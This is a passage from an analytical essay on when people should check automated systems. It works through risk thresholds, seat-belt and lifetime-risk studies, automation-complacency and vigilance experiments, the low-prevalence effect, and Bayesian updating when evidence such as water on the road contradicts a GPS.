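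Another philosopher, Martin Smith, has tried to avoid the problem by defining negligible risks as abnormal outcomes, which would need a special explanation if they happened. If a bus that normally takes 20 minutes takes longer, something must have gone wrong, but a lottery win needs no special explanation, however unlikely it is. Abnormality doesn't add up as probability does, so it makes no difference how many types of asbestos there are. But Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, object that the worst dangers are often the most abnormal. High levels of radon, a radioactive gas, are more abnormal and deadlier than ordinary levels. The chain of faults on the Royal Majesty was about as abnormal as a navigation failure can be.

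Lundgren and Stefánsson's simplest objection concerns precautions that cost nothing. Two playground paints might be identical except that one could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the chance that such a child will visit is below the threshold, the paints are equally good under a strict de minimis principle. But the safe paint is better, because it is never worse and might save a child. Setting the threshold in terms of expected cost leads to the same mistake. The checking rule avoids it because it has no fixed threshold, so a free precaution is worth taking against any risk.

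Some people who manage risks for a living also defend the principle. Aven and Seif called it a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) quotes this passage and replies to it. The principle can work well as a shortcut. If very small risks usually take a lot of money or effort to reduce, a threshold will often give the same answer as a full calculation, with less work. The shortcut fails when a very small risk is easy to reduce, as with a two-second glance at a second receiver.

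### One trip or a lifetime of trips

In the 1970s, most American motorists did not wear seat belts, even though they knew that belts worked. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, suggested that they were thinking about one trip at a time. By their estimate, about 1 trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Every safe trip rewarded the driver who had not bothered with the belt and mildly punished the one who had. But an average American made about 800 trips a year, or 40,000 in 50 years of driving. The chance of at least one fatal accident over that time is

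1 − (1 − 1/3,500,000)⁴⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.011,

or about 1 in 100, and the chance of at least one disabling injury is about 1 in 3.

Slovic and his colleagues tested whether considering the risk over many trips would change people's minds. They recruited 79 people, mostly students, through the University of Oregon newspaper and randomly divided them into two groups. The groups did not differ in how often they wore seat belts or how effective they thought belts were. One group read the risks per trip, and the other read the risks over 40,000 trips.

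| Response | Read the risk per trip | Read the lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected their own belt use to change | Under 10% (4 of 41) | 39% (all expected an increase) |
| Favoured a law requiring seat belts or air bags | 54% | 78% |

When the participants later saw both versions, 80% found the lifetime argument more convincing.

The experiment may overstate the effect of the numbers alone, because each group also read advice about wearing a seat belt. People given the single-trip figures read that it was "just not necessary", while those given the lifetime figures read that it was "quite important". The participants also reported only what they expected to do. Slovic and colleagues were not sure the effect would last through a few hundred more safe trips, and they thought that laws or air bags might be needed instead.

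A decision based on expected cost should be the same whether we consider one trip or a lifetime of trips. Suppose wearing a seat belt costs 10 cents in time and discomfort and would prevent half of the deaths. On one trip, it saves 0.5 × $10 million ÷ 3.5 million, or about $1.43. Over 40,000 trips, it costs $4,000 and saves about $57,000. Either way, the belt is worth about 14 times its cost. But someone who ignored any risk below one in a million would see no reason to wear the belt when considering each trip separately, yet would wear it when considering the lifetime risk.

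Slovic and colleagues nevertheless saw "an element of rationality" in not wearing seat belts. They argued that people can worry about only so many things, and have to ignore dangers such as falling lifts and bursting dams to get on with their lives. But passengers can do little about a falling lift, and inspectors already check the cables. Fastening a seat belt takes a couple of seconds and soon becomes a habit that requires no worry.

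### A policy of never checking

A driver who stops checking an autopilot usually does so out of habit, not as a new decision on each trip, so the risk to consider is the total risk over many trips. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with crossing the road. It estimates that failing to look both ways carries a roughly 8 in a million risk of serious injury per crossing. For someone who crosses one road a day for 70 years without looking, that adds up to about an 18% chance.

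Suppose an autopilot would kill an inattentive driver on one trip in a million. Over 40,000 trips, a driver who never checks has a 3.9% chance of being killed, or about 1 in 26. The cost of watching also adds up over those trips. If each takes half an hour, the driver would have to watch for 20,000 hours, at a cost of $360,000. The average loss without watching is about $400,000, so watching is barely worth its cost, and only if the driver catches at least nine errors in ten.

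With an autopilot ten times as safe, the lifetime risk is about 1 in 250, which is still far above Buffon's threshold. Yet continuous watching would cost $360,000 and save at most $40,000. Ten two-second glances per trip, at the most difficult places, would cost $4,000 over a lifetime and would be worth making if they caught more than a tenth of the fatal errors. Someone who applied the threshold to single trips would therefore skip glances that are worth making, while someone who applied it to a lifetime might conclude that they should keep watching even when the cost exceeds the benefit.

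Some defenders of the de minimis principle would also reject the single-trip view. In 2016, Yoaav Isaacs showed that Nicholas Smith's principle, combined with another principle Smith accepts, sometimes allows a person to take any amount of risk for any reward, however small. According to Kosonen, Smith and Monton replied that people should evaluate similar choices together. If so, a driver can't dismiss the risk of 40,000 similar trips by considering each trip separately. This leaves open how many choices to group together, and a driver's trips could be grouped with those of every other owner of the same car.

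### Losses too large to absorb

One argument for going by expected value is that the average result over many repetitions will probably be close to it. This works for detours, because a driver who loses half an hour today can make it up over the following weeks. It works badly for a loss that ends the series, since a bankrupt shipping company has no later voyages on which to recover.

The remedy is to give a ruinous loss more weight than its dollar amount. In 1738, the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the value of money to a person grows with the logarithm of the amount they have, so each further dollar lost hurts more. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people playing a farm-management game could insure against five hazards for $500 each. The average loss from each hazard was $495, but if the rarest one struck, they would lose the farm. The third column below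 applies Bernoulli's formula to a farmer who owns $250,000, an invented figure.

| Chance of the loss | Size of the loss | Most that insurance is worth | Players who insured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $247,500 | $2,292 | 33% |
| 1% | $49,500 | $551 | 45% |
| 5% | $9,900 | $505 | 52% |
| 10% | $4,950 | $499 | 49% |
| 25% | $1,980 | $496 | 73% |

The farmer should be most willing to insure against the rarest loss and should not insure against the two most common ones, but the players did nearly the opposite. They may have been less careful because the farm was imaginary. However, Slovic and colleagues note that real customers also like policies that cover small, likely losses, and that even 90% subsidies barely increased flood insurance sales.

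For a shipowner with one uninsured vessel, a $7 million grounding therefore counts as more than $7 million in the checking rule. The $10 million figure for a death doesn't need a similar increase, because economists derive figures like it from what people will pay to avoid small chances of dying.

### Risks to other people

A seat belt mainly protects the person who wears it, but watching the road also protects pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars. These people gain nothing when the driver rests, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk.

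Suppose 50,000 of a town's 100,000 residents drive cars that steer themselves. Each driver makes 800 trips a year without watching the road, and on each trip the car has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing somebody outside it. A driver's chance of killing anyone in a given year is 1 in 12,500, which is below Buffon's threshold. Each trip adds only one in a trillion to the average resident's risk of death. But together the drivers make 40 million trips a year, so about four people die each year. Kosonen argues more generally that discounting small probabilities can permit severe harm for little or no benefit if the risk is spread thinly enough over many people.

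Each trip imposes an expected loss of $1 on other people. Giving 100 seconds of attention at the busiest crossings costs 50 cents, so it is worth doing if it would prevent most of these deaths. A driver who counts only their own losses would skip it. The checking rule gives the right answer only if *L* includes everyone's losses.

Some people would say that a risk to a stranger needs a stronger justification than an equal risk to oneself. They can't require zero risk, because even attentive drivers impose some, but they could reasonably require drivers to take easy precautions without first working out whether each one is worth the effort.

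### One defect in every car

Slovic and colleagues assumed that accidents are independent when they calculated lifetime risks. That assumption is reasonable for drivers who make their own mistakes, but cars that run the same software can fail together, as hundreds of Waymo cars did in the San Francisco power cut.

Imagine two fleets of a million cars. In the first, each car has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a fatal failure, independently of the others. About ten people die each year, and more than 20 die in only about one year in 600. In the second fleet, the only danger is a faulty update, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing 10,000 fatal crashes on the same morning. The average is again ten deaths a year, and each owner's risk is again 1 in 100,000.

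An owner who considers only personal risk has no reason to prefer either fleet, but a regulator does, because ten thousand crashes in one morning would overwhelm the hospitals and make later crashes harder to survive. The regulator also can't dismiss the danger by pointing to each owner's tiny risk, since the chance of the disaster itself is 1 in 1,000 per year.

A record without deaths is also much weaker evidence that the second fleet is safe. The first fleet would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through one year without a death, while the second would have a 99% chance of getting through ten years without one.

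Checking can be more valuable in the second fleet if a defect appears gradually. The first driver to notice and report it may save thousands of others, but that driver bears the whole burden of checking, so drivers who consider only themselves will check too little. The manufacturer can get a similar benefit by sending each update to 1% of the cars first. That would reduce deaths on the worst morning from 10,000 to about 100, provided the defect appears before the other cars receive the update.

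## Do people check less than they should?

A laboratory is a good place to judge people's behavior against the checking rule, because the experimenter decides when the machine fails. But few experiments assign a value to the effort of checking or the harm from a missed failure, so most show how much people check but not how much they should.

### Four gauges and two other jobs

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) started this line of research with the experiment in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. In it, 40 people flew a simple flight simulation on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. They had three tasks to do at once: keep a drifting target in the middle of a window with a joystick, switch pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and watch four gauges for faults. A computer routine did most of the gauge monitoring for them.

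*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment with 24 people that seems to be the first of the two in the 1993 paper. In every ten-minute block, 16 faults pushed a pointer away from the centre of its gauge. If the automated routine detected the fault, a red light came on and the routine corrected it within four seconds. If the routine missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key. If they didn't, the pointer went back by itself, and they got no sign that there had been a failure.

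For one group, the routine's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of this group, and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For a second group, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The first group detected 33% of the faults the routine missed, and the second detected 82%. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but after about 20 minutes the gap was large.

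Parasuraman's team had predicted this from the work of the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it and keep that view as long as the device behaves the same way. In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the routine off. The constant-reliability group then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the other group, although both groups had detected faults well by hand during practice.

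In the 1993 paper's other experiment, watching the gauges was the only task, and participants caught nearly every failure, however reliable the routine was. So they could see the faults, and they missed many only when they had other tasks as well as a reliable routine.

Parasuraman's team took all these results as the first experimental evidence of complacency. The contrast between one task and three is weak evidence for that, because an ideal monitor would also check the gauges less when it had a target to steer. Every look at the gauges would then take attention away from steering, which isn't a concern when there is nothing else to look at.

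The contrast between the two groups is better evidence. The variable-reliability group caught more than twice as many failures, and Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the groups steered or managed the fuel. If people can catch many more failures without doing anything else worse, those who don't are probably checking too little. (The groups were small, though, and the extra watching may have been tiring in a way that nobody measured.)

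Within the constant group, the level of reliability made no significant difference, which is also odd. Someone whose routine misses 7 faults in every 16 has much more to gain from watching than someone whose routine misses 2. With about six people at each constant level, a moderate difference between the levels could have gone undetected. But people whose routine missed 7 also had more to gain than the variable group, whose routine missed 4.5 on average, and they still caught far fewer failures. It is hard to see why an ideal monitor would watch the worse machine less.

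### Twelve failures an hour

Real equipment is far more reliable than the routine in this experiment. Even the better version failed twice every ten minutes, or 12 times an hour. A GPS receiver that fails silently once in 10,000 hours is 120,000 times as reliable. Critics could fairly ask whether results from an experiment with so many failures apply to machines that rarely fail.

Robert Molloy and Parasuraman answered part of this complaint in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). In their experiment, the automation failed only once in a half-hour session, either early or late. People who also had the steering and fuel tasks were more likely to miss the failure than people who only monitored the automation, and they were more likely to miss it late in the session than early. The effect therefore persists even when failures are rare.

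But one failure in half an hour is still 20,000 times as frequent as one in 10,000 hours. The participants also knew that someone was studying how well they watched. A driver who has used lane centring for two years without trouble has less reason to expect a failure, so the laboratory results may underestimate how many such drivers would miss one. The results are even weaker evidence about whether such a driver would be wrong not to look.

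### What a missed failure proves

Moray and Inagaki object that even an optimal monitor misses some failures, so a low detection rate does not prove bad monitoring. In the passage that Aerossurance quotes, they add that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

In the 1993 experiment, each fault lasted ten seconds. A participant who looked at the gauges every 30 seconds, and recognised any fault present, would catch a third of the faults, almost exactly the constant-reliability group's rate. Looking every 12 seconds would catch 83%, about the other group's rate. The supposedly complacent constant-reliability group may therefore have been looking at the gauges 20 times in ten minutes, while also steering and pumping fuel.

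They would have needed 50 looks instead of 20 to match the other group. With a routine that failed twice in ten minutes, the 30 extra looks would have caught one more failure. Whether that is worth 30 looks depends on how much harm a missed failure does and what else they could have used those looks for. The experiment set neither. Participants were instructed to focus on steering and fuel but also to supervise the routine and deal with anything it missed, so they had to decide for themselves how much steering error to accept for each failure they caught.

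Researchers can learn more about whether people check too little by counting how often they look than by counting the failures they miss. In 2005, Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman recorded the eye movements of air traffic controllers who had an automated aid for spotting aircraft on conflicting paths. When the aid failed to flag a conflict, the controllers who missed it had looked at the radar less than those who caught it. But this doesn't show whether the controllers who looked less were checking too little or the others were checking too much. Moray calls monitors who check less than the optimum complacent, those who check the optimal amount eutactic, and those who check more than the optimum sceptical.

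Bagheri and Jamieson tried to calculate the missing optimum with a sampling model. In the model, the best way to divide attention did not depend on how reliable the automation was. When they applied it to data from earlier experiments, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had divided their attention less efficiently than they could have, but became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson argued that this improvement does not fit complacency, because people lulled by a reliable machine should become less efficient as the session goes on.

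If the reanalysis is right that the optimum is the same for every level of reliability, the two halves of the constant group need not have differed. But the constant and variable groups would then also have had the same optimum, and they behaved so differently that at least one group must have been some way off it. Bagheri and Jamieson accept that people with constant, reliable automation monitored inefficiently, but they dispute the cause, since a person who is still learning to do three tasks at once will also start badly and improve. Any such optimum also depends on the penalties in the model, which the researchers chose and the participants never saw.

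### Counting the checks directly

Defenders of the concept replied with experiments that measured checking directly. The best known is Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), in which twenty-four participants operated a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When a fault occurred, a decision aid diagnosed it and recommended a repair. Participants could verify the diagnosis by calling up system readings. The experimenters knew which readings were needed to verify each diagnosis fully, so they could measure complacency as the share of those readings that a participant did not call up.

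This avoids much of Moray and Inagaki's objection, because it measures what people looked at rather than whether they missed a failure. On average, participants checked less than the full set of readings, even though the experimenters had told them to cross-check every diagnosis. Those who checked least were also the most likely to accept a wrong diagnosis when one finally came.

Before the main task, some participants had trained with an aid that occasionally gave a wrong diagnosis, while the others had only been told that it could. Those who had seen it fail checked more of the readings, though still not all of them. This fits the research on decisions from experience, in which risks people have experienced affect their choices more than risks they have only read about. It also qualifies a finding in Parasuraman and Manzey's review that practice alone does not overcome complacency. Practice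 with a reliable machine mostly teaches people that it works, unless it includes failures that give them a reason to check.

A trainer who uses this method has to choose the failures carefully. In a companion experiment from the same year, the aid sometimes failed to report a fault during training. Participants who had experienced this became better at watching for unreported faults, but did not verify the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. The officers of the Royal Majesty learned an equally narrow lesson from years of GPS dropouts. There are too many kinds of rare failure for any training course to include them all.

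### Was complete verification the right standard?

Parasuraman and Manzey (Manzey also worked on the spacecraft experiments) concluded that results like these rule out light checking as a rational strategy. The experiments can't show this, because they used complete verification as the standard and set no penalty for checking. Complete verification is optimal only if the last reading is worth the effort of looking at it.

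An invented example shows how far the two standards can differ. Suppose verifying a diagnosis takes six readings of three seconds each. The aid is wrong once in 20 diagnoses, and acting on a wrong one wastes five minutes, so accepting every diagnosis unchecked wastes an average of 15 seconds per diagnosis. Suppose also that the first reading exposes half of the wrong diagnoses, and each further reading exposes half of the rest. The first reading then saves 7.5 seconds on average and the second saves 3.75, so both are worth taking. The third would save less than two seconds, so the best policy is to stop after two of the six readings. The experimenters would score anyone who did so as two thirds complacent. If a wrong diagnosis wasted 50 minutes instead, five of the six readings would be worth taking.

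Participants had accepted a task that included an instruction to cross-check every diagnosis, and they didn't fully follow it, so by that standard they were complacent. An employer who gives the same instruction has good reason to want it followed, since the employer may know about losses that the operator doesn't. But a person who breaks the rule may still be using their time sensibly, and these experiments provided no way to distinguish that from carelessness.

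The effect of training is harder to reconcile with people checking the right amount. The two groups had the same aid, instructions and available readings, so the best amount of checking was the same for both. They checked different amounts, so at least one group checked the wrong amount. The group that checked more wasn't necessarily closer to the best amount, although its members had better evidence about how the aid behaved.

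Experiments with explicit payoffs, such as the contract experiment in *Click Or Skip*, come closest to showing that people check too little for rare problems, though participants in that experiment lost only about three cents by skipping checks. Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle the dispute. In it, people would do several jobs at once, know how much they lose by each check and each missed failure, and encounter a failure only after weeks of reliable operation.

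### Longer glances with lane centring

Researchers can also test whether people monitor sensibly by comparing their behavior with that of a simulated ideal monitor that has human limitations. Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala (2025), in *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*, did this for drivers who use a touchscreen. Their simulated driver learns by trial and error when to look at the road and when at the screen.

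While looking at the screen, the simulated driver has to estimate the car's position from where the car was last and how it was moving. The estimate becomes less certain with every tenth of a second. The driver loses a point for each tenth of a second that the car is off the road, and more for straying far from the speed limit. It earns points for finding the target on the screen. At each moment it compares the score it expects from each task, and it looks back at the road when the growing risk outweighs the value of finishing the search. Lane centring makes the risk grow more slowly, so the best glance at the screen is longer.

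Jokinen and his colleagues first fitted the model to a driving-simulator study in which people searched screens of six or nine items while driving at 60 or 120 kilometres per hour. The model accounted for 89% of the variation in average glance length, but only 53% of the variation in how far the car drifted from the middle of its lane. Without further adjustment, they then compared the model with 27,676 episodes of touchscreen use, recorded on 7,511 trips in more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles. Real drivers, like the simulated one, took longer glances with lane centring on and shorter ones at higher speeds. Here the model accounted for 97% of the variation.

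That figure is less impressive than it looks, since it comes from only six averages (three ranges of speed, with lane centring on and off). The model also predicted glances that were somewhat too long with lane centring and too short without it, so it exaggerated the effect of the technology. The road data can't show that lane centring caused the longer glances, because the cars that steered themselves also controlled their own speed, and drivers may have switched the system on mainly when the road was easy. The data don't include traffic or weather, so no one can check whether they did.

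Even so, under this model, it is hard to treat a longer glance as proof of complacency. If the car holds its lane better, the driver loses less by looking away, and it would be a mistake to ignore that change in risk. At the lower speed, the simulated driver's estimates even slightly favoured leaving the steering to lane centring over correcting it with imperfect eyesight.

Jokinen and colleagues claim only that people who use a screen while driving will adapt well to the conditions, given their goals. They say their theory does not make multitasking at the wheel "inherently rational, best, or safest". Their simulated driver tries to stay in its lane at the right speed, on a road with no other cars or pedestrians. *L* in the checking rule therefore leaves out the worst losses, which lane centring does little to prevent. A glance that is the right length on the simulated road may be much too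 long behind a lorry that is about to brake.

The model also cannot establish how long glances ought to be. Its designers chose how heavily to weigh driving against searching so that the model would balance the two realistically, and a heavier weight on driving would have given shorter glances. The model can therefore explain why glances get longer with lane centring, but their length without it depends partly on an assumption about what drivers want.

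Human drivers also learn very differently from the simulated driver. During training, the simulated driver repeatedly went without sight of the road for up to five seconds at a time, and ran off the road as often as it needed to learn the consequences. People cannot learn this way. Most drivers have used lane centring only on trips when it worked, so they may adapt very well to how it usually behaves but hardly at all to how it fails.

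### Looking without seeing

So far, this section has covered people looking too seldom, which is at least partly a choice. But people also miss failures that they are looking straight at. In 1997, Jacqueline Duley and her colleagues changed the original flight simulation by placing the gauges on top of the steering display, so that participants had them in view the whole time they were steering. The participants still detected the automation's failures poorly.

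Reichenbach and colleagues later found the same thing with the spacecraft simulation. Some participants called up every reading they needed to expose a wrong diagnosis, but accepted the diagnosis anyway. By the measure Bahner's team had used, these people were not complacent. But it seems that they did not take in the readings, or did not compare them with the aid's diagnosis.

The officers of the Royal Majesty looked at the GPS receiver every hour but overlooked the letters SOL and DR, so they would also have passed a test that counted only how often they looked.

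In the checking rule, looking without seeing lowers *q*, the chance that a check reveals the error. The calculation with looks every 12 or 30 seconds assumed that every look at a fault revealed it. If half of the looks failed, the constant-reliability group would have needed to look about every 15 seconds to catch a third of the faults, and the case for calling them inattentive would be weaker still. Researchers would then have to explain why so many looks failed. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that people can stop attending to a display while still looking at it, particularly when a reliable machine gives them no reason to expect anything unusual there.

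Telling people to be more careful is likely to make them look more often, but it may do much less to help them catch failures, because they cannot simply decide to notice what they don't expect.

### Why people miss what is rare

People are also worse at finding things that are seldom there, even when searching is their only task. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) by asking participants whether cluttered images, which resembled luggage X-rays, contained a tool. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

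It also affects experts. In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped a set of mammograms into the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is very rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When they read the same cases in a session where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Some of these misses are simple slips. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that people who repeatedly answer "no" sometimes press the key before they can stop themselves. When the researchers let participants correct their last answer, the effect disappeared. But Wolfe's group found that many misses remained with harder images. People stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, and they want stronger evidence before they say yes.

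Wanting stronger evidence can be entirely reasonable. Let *p* be the share of images that contain a target, *M* the cost of missing one and *F* the cost of a false alarm. An ideal observer works out how many times more likely the visible evidence would be with a target than without one, and says yes when that ratio is greater than

(1 − *p*)/*p* × *F*/*M*.

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the threshold is 1 when half of the images have targets and 99 when one in a hundred does. An ideal observer will therefore miss a larger share of targets as they become rarer. The table compares the participants in Wolfe's experiment with two ideal observers, using the standard model of signal detection, in which the evidence varies randomly along a bell curve. Both observers have eyesight that would make them miss 7% of targets if half of the images had targets and the two kinds of error were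 equally bad.

| Images with a target | Missed by participants | Ideal observer, miss as bad as a false alarm | Ideal observer, miss 99 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 16% | 22% | 1% |
| 1% | 30% | 51% | 7% |

The comparison is rough, because searching a cluttered image involves more than one judgement. But if a miss were no worse than a false alarm, the participants, if anything, missed too few rare targets. If a miss were 99 times as bad, as it might well be for a bomb in a suitcase, missing 30% would be a serious failure. The low-prevalence effect is therefore a problem only when people respond to how rare the target is without taking enough account of how bad a miss would be.

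A driver who watches for steering errors is in a similar position. Errors are far rarer than one in a hundred, and missing one is usually far more than 99 times as bad as touching the wheel needlessly, so the driver should probably keep a low threshold for intervening. But over hundreds of safe trips, the driver gets constant practice in dismissing odd movements of the car and hardly any in acting on them.

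### Does attention run out?

People may also get worse at monitoring the longer they do it. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth first measured this decline, called the vigilance decrement, in the 1940s, because radar operators were missing submarines towards the end of their shifts. He had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in small steps, once a second, and occasionally jumped a double step. Participants missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

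A detection rate can fall for several reasons. People may have learned that signals are rare and want more evidence before they respond, which could be as reasonable as it is in a visual search. They may become less able to tell a signal from its background. Or their minds may wander completely for a few seconds at a time, so that they would miss anything on the display. Only the first can be part of a sensible strategy. The other two are limits on what people can do, so it makes little sense to call someone "complacent" because of them.

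Researchers still disagree about how large and how unavoidable those limits are. Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that no one can stay perfectly vigilant continuously. Attention rises and falls with rhythms in the brain, and in studies of aviation, healthcare and security, performance declines quickly however expert or motivated people are. Soldiers from elite units and experienced meditators have lapses too. On this view, an employer who asks someone to watch a reliable machine for hours is asking for a level of attention that training and discipline can't provide.

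In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley report a more reassuring result. They modelled people's responses in a cognitive monitoring task and found that vigilance hardly changed. These tasks require people to judge the meaning of what they see, such as whether a number is out of range, rather than spot a faint signal.

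The two findings are compatible, because attention can be imperfect from the first minute without getting much worse. Sharpe is surely right that nobody watches perfectly, but that doesn't show how fast attention declines. Gyles and colleagues show that it doesn't decline steeply in every task. In the 1993 flight simulation, too, people whose automation kept changing got better at catching its failures over the first hour. But they had two other tasks to do and a failure to deal with every couple of minutes, which is very different from supervising a car that is steering itself correctly.

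For a driver, the size of the decline matters more than whether it can be avoided altogether. If the chance of catching a fatal error drops from 90% to 85% during a long drive, the break-even point for continuous watching moves by only about 6%, which would hardly ever change the decision. If it drops to 50%, a car that was worth watching at the start of the trip may no longer be worth watching by the end. Worse, if the car still needs supervision by then, the driver would miss half of its fatal errors.

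## What if other evidence contradicts the machine?

A driver who has good reason not to check a GPS's directions may still notice something that doesn't fit them, such as a barrier, a road sign in the wrong language or water across the road. A low failure rate can justify not looking for such evidence, but it doesn't justify ignoring what the driver has already seen. Using that evidence takes no further searching, and the GPS is now more likely to be wrong than on an ordinary trip, so the usual failure rate no longer applies.

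### Water across the road

With Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, we can calculate how much contradictory evidence raises the chance that the machine is wrong. Suppose one GPS instruction in 10,000 is wrong. Suppose also that half of the wrong instructions lead to water across the road, but only 1 in 100,000 correct ones do. Out of 10 million instructions, 1,000 are wrong, and 500 of those lead to water. About 100 of the 9,999,000 correct instructions also lead to water. So when a driver sees water, the instruction is wrong in 500 of about 600 cases, and the chance of an error has risen from 0.01% to about 83%.

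The calculation is quicker with odds. Before the driver sees the water, the odds that the instruction is wrong are 1 to 9,999. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the instruction is wrong than if it is right, which here is 0.5 ÷ 0.00001, or 50,000. Multiplying the two gives

1/9,999 × 50,000 ≈ 5,

so the odds are now about 5 to 1 that the instruction is wrong.

The calculation already includes the navigator's record of being right thousands of times, in the 9,999. A driver who then concludes that the water must be shallow because the navigator is never wrong would be counting the same evidence twice.

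The chance of an error depends heavily on how often correct routes lead through water. After heavy rain, 1 in 1,000 might, which makes the likelihood ratio 500 and the chance of an error only about 5%. The driver should still stop. If turning round takes ten minutes, worth $3 at $18 an hour, and following a wrong instruction would ruin a $15,000 car, turning round is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error exceeds about 1 in 5,000.

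Weaker clues can add up to a strong case. On the Royal Majesty, the officers missed a buoy, then heard reports of a yellow light and of high red lights that should not have been there. Suppose that each of these was 20 times as likely if the GPS was wrong, and that the GPS was wrong on one voyage in 10,000. Any one of them would raise the chance of an error to only about 1 in 500, and an officer could find an innocent explanation. All three together have a likelihood ratio of 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000, and raise the chance to 44%. An officer who weighs each clue separately against the GPS's whole record will never get there. (Multiplying is correct only if the clues have no other common cause. Fog that hides one buoy will probably hide the next, so a second missing buoy in fog adds little.)

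### Drivers who followed the GPS

Some drivers do ignore strong evidence. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding “Death by GPS”*, collected cases in which satellite navigation played a part in a catastrophe. They asked police departments and US safety agencies whether anyone kept a database of such incidents, and found none. They turned instead to news reports, which public health researchers sometimes use to study rare events. They searched the news database LexisNexis for English-language stories from 2010 onwards and found 408 relevant articles. After removing opinion columns and repeated accounts of the same event, they had 158 incidents, in which 52 people died.

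Ninety of the incidents were crashes. In 51 of these, a single vehicle hit something, often a wall, a guardrail or a low bridge. Another 31 incidents left people stranded, 25 were long detours, 7 involved driving on the wrong side of the road and 5 were trespasses. Missing or wrong information about the road, such as its surface, its width or the height of a bridge, contributed to 64 incidents, more than half of those with an identifiable technical cause. None came from an inaccurate position, so the navigators had no position error to warn about, and the evidence that something was wrong was mostly outside the vehicle.

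That evidence varied a great deal in strength. One tourist drove a rental car across a beach and into the sea. A driver in Belgium set out for a nearby railway station and ended up in Croatia, after passing road signs in several languages. But a family stranded for four days in the Australian outback had taken their dirt road for a shortcut. Correct shortcuts often use dirt roads, so the likelihood ratio of a dirt road is not very high. Another driver, told to turn right at night, turned onto a railway that ran beside the slip road. The turn was an understandable mistake, but the driver stayed on the tracks for ten kilometres, until a train came. (The driver jumped out in time.)

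Among the drivers whose home area Lin and colleagues could identify, 78% were away from home. One, who had driven into a swamp, said she didn't know the area, "so I just thought it was okay". People away from home have less local knowledge to check the navigator's instructions against. But they also use navigators more, so the 78% does not show that a trip is riskier for a stranger than for a local.

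Not all of these people believed a machine over their own eyes, since distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents. A driver who killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map wasn't looking at the road, so the driver didn't weigh the evidence and reject it.

News reports also can't give a rate, because journalists choose unusual and deadly events and nobody knows how many trips the 158 incidents came from. To find out how often drivers ignore water across the road, a researcher would also need to count those who saw it and turned round, whom newspapers don't report. Even the mix of incidents may be misleading. Collisions with buildings, walls, guardrails and low bridges were 42% of the crashes in the collection but under 2% of those in a sample of US police reports. Lin and colleagues conclude that crashes involving navigators are of a different kind, which is plausible, but journalists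 may also be more likely to report a crash when a lorry gets wedged under a bridge.

### Failing to look or failing to believe?

An experiment can include the people who get it right. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students steered towards a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map. The session included 100 events that needed a response. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do, but it missed six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

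The students with the aid made both kinds of error. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid had not announced, while the students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same events. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

The abstract of the 1999 paper presents this as evidence that people did better without the aid. Yet in the NASA report, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 for those without it. They responded correctly to 94% of the 88 events where the aid was right, against 82% for the others, and to 47% of the 12 events where it was wrong, against about 99%. At those rates, and if every event mattered equally, the aid would be worth having as long as it was wrong on fewer than about one in five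 events. In a real aircraft, though, one missed event can matter more than a hundred others.

A Bayesian who looked at the right gauge would never have followed a wrong instruction, because the gauges were infallible. So a student who followed one either hadn't looked at the gauge or hadn't believed it. Only not looking could be a sensible way to save effort, and even that is doubtful here, because the aided students steered no better with the time they saved. They also underestimated the aid, believing on average that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%.

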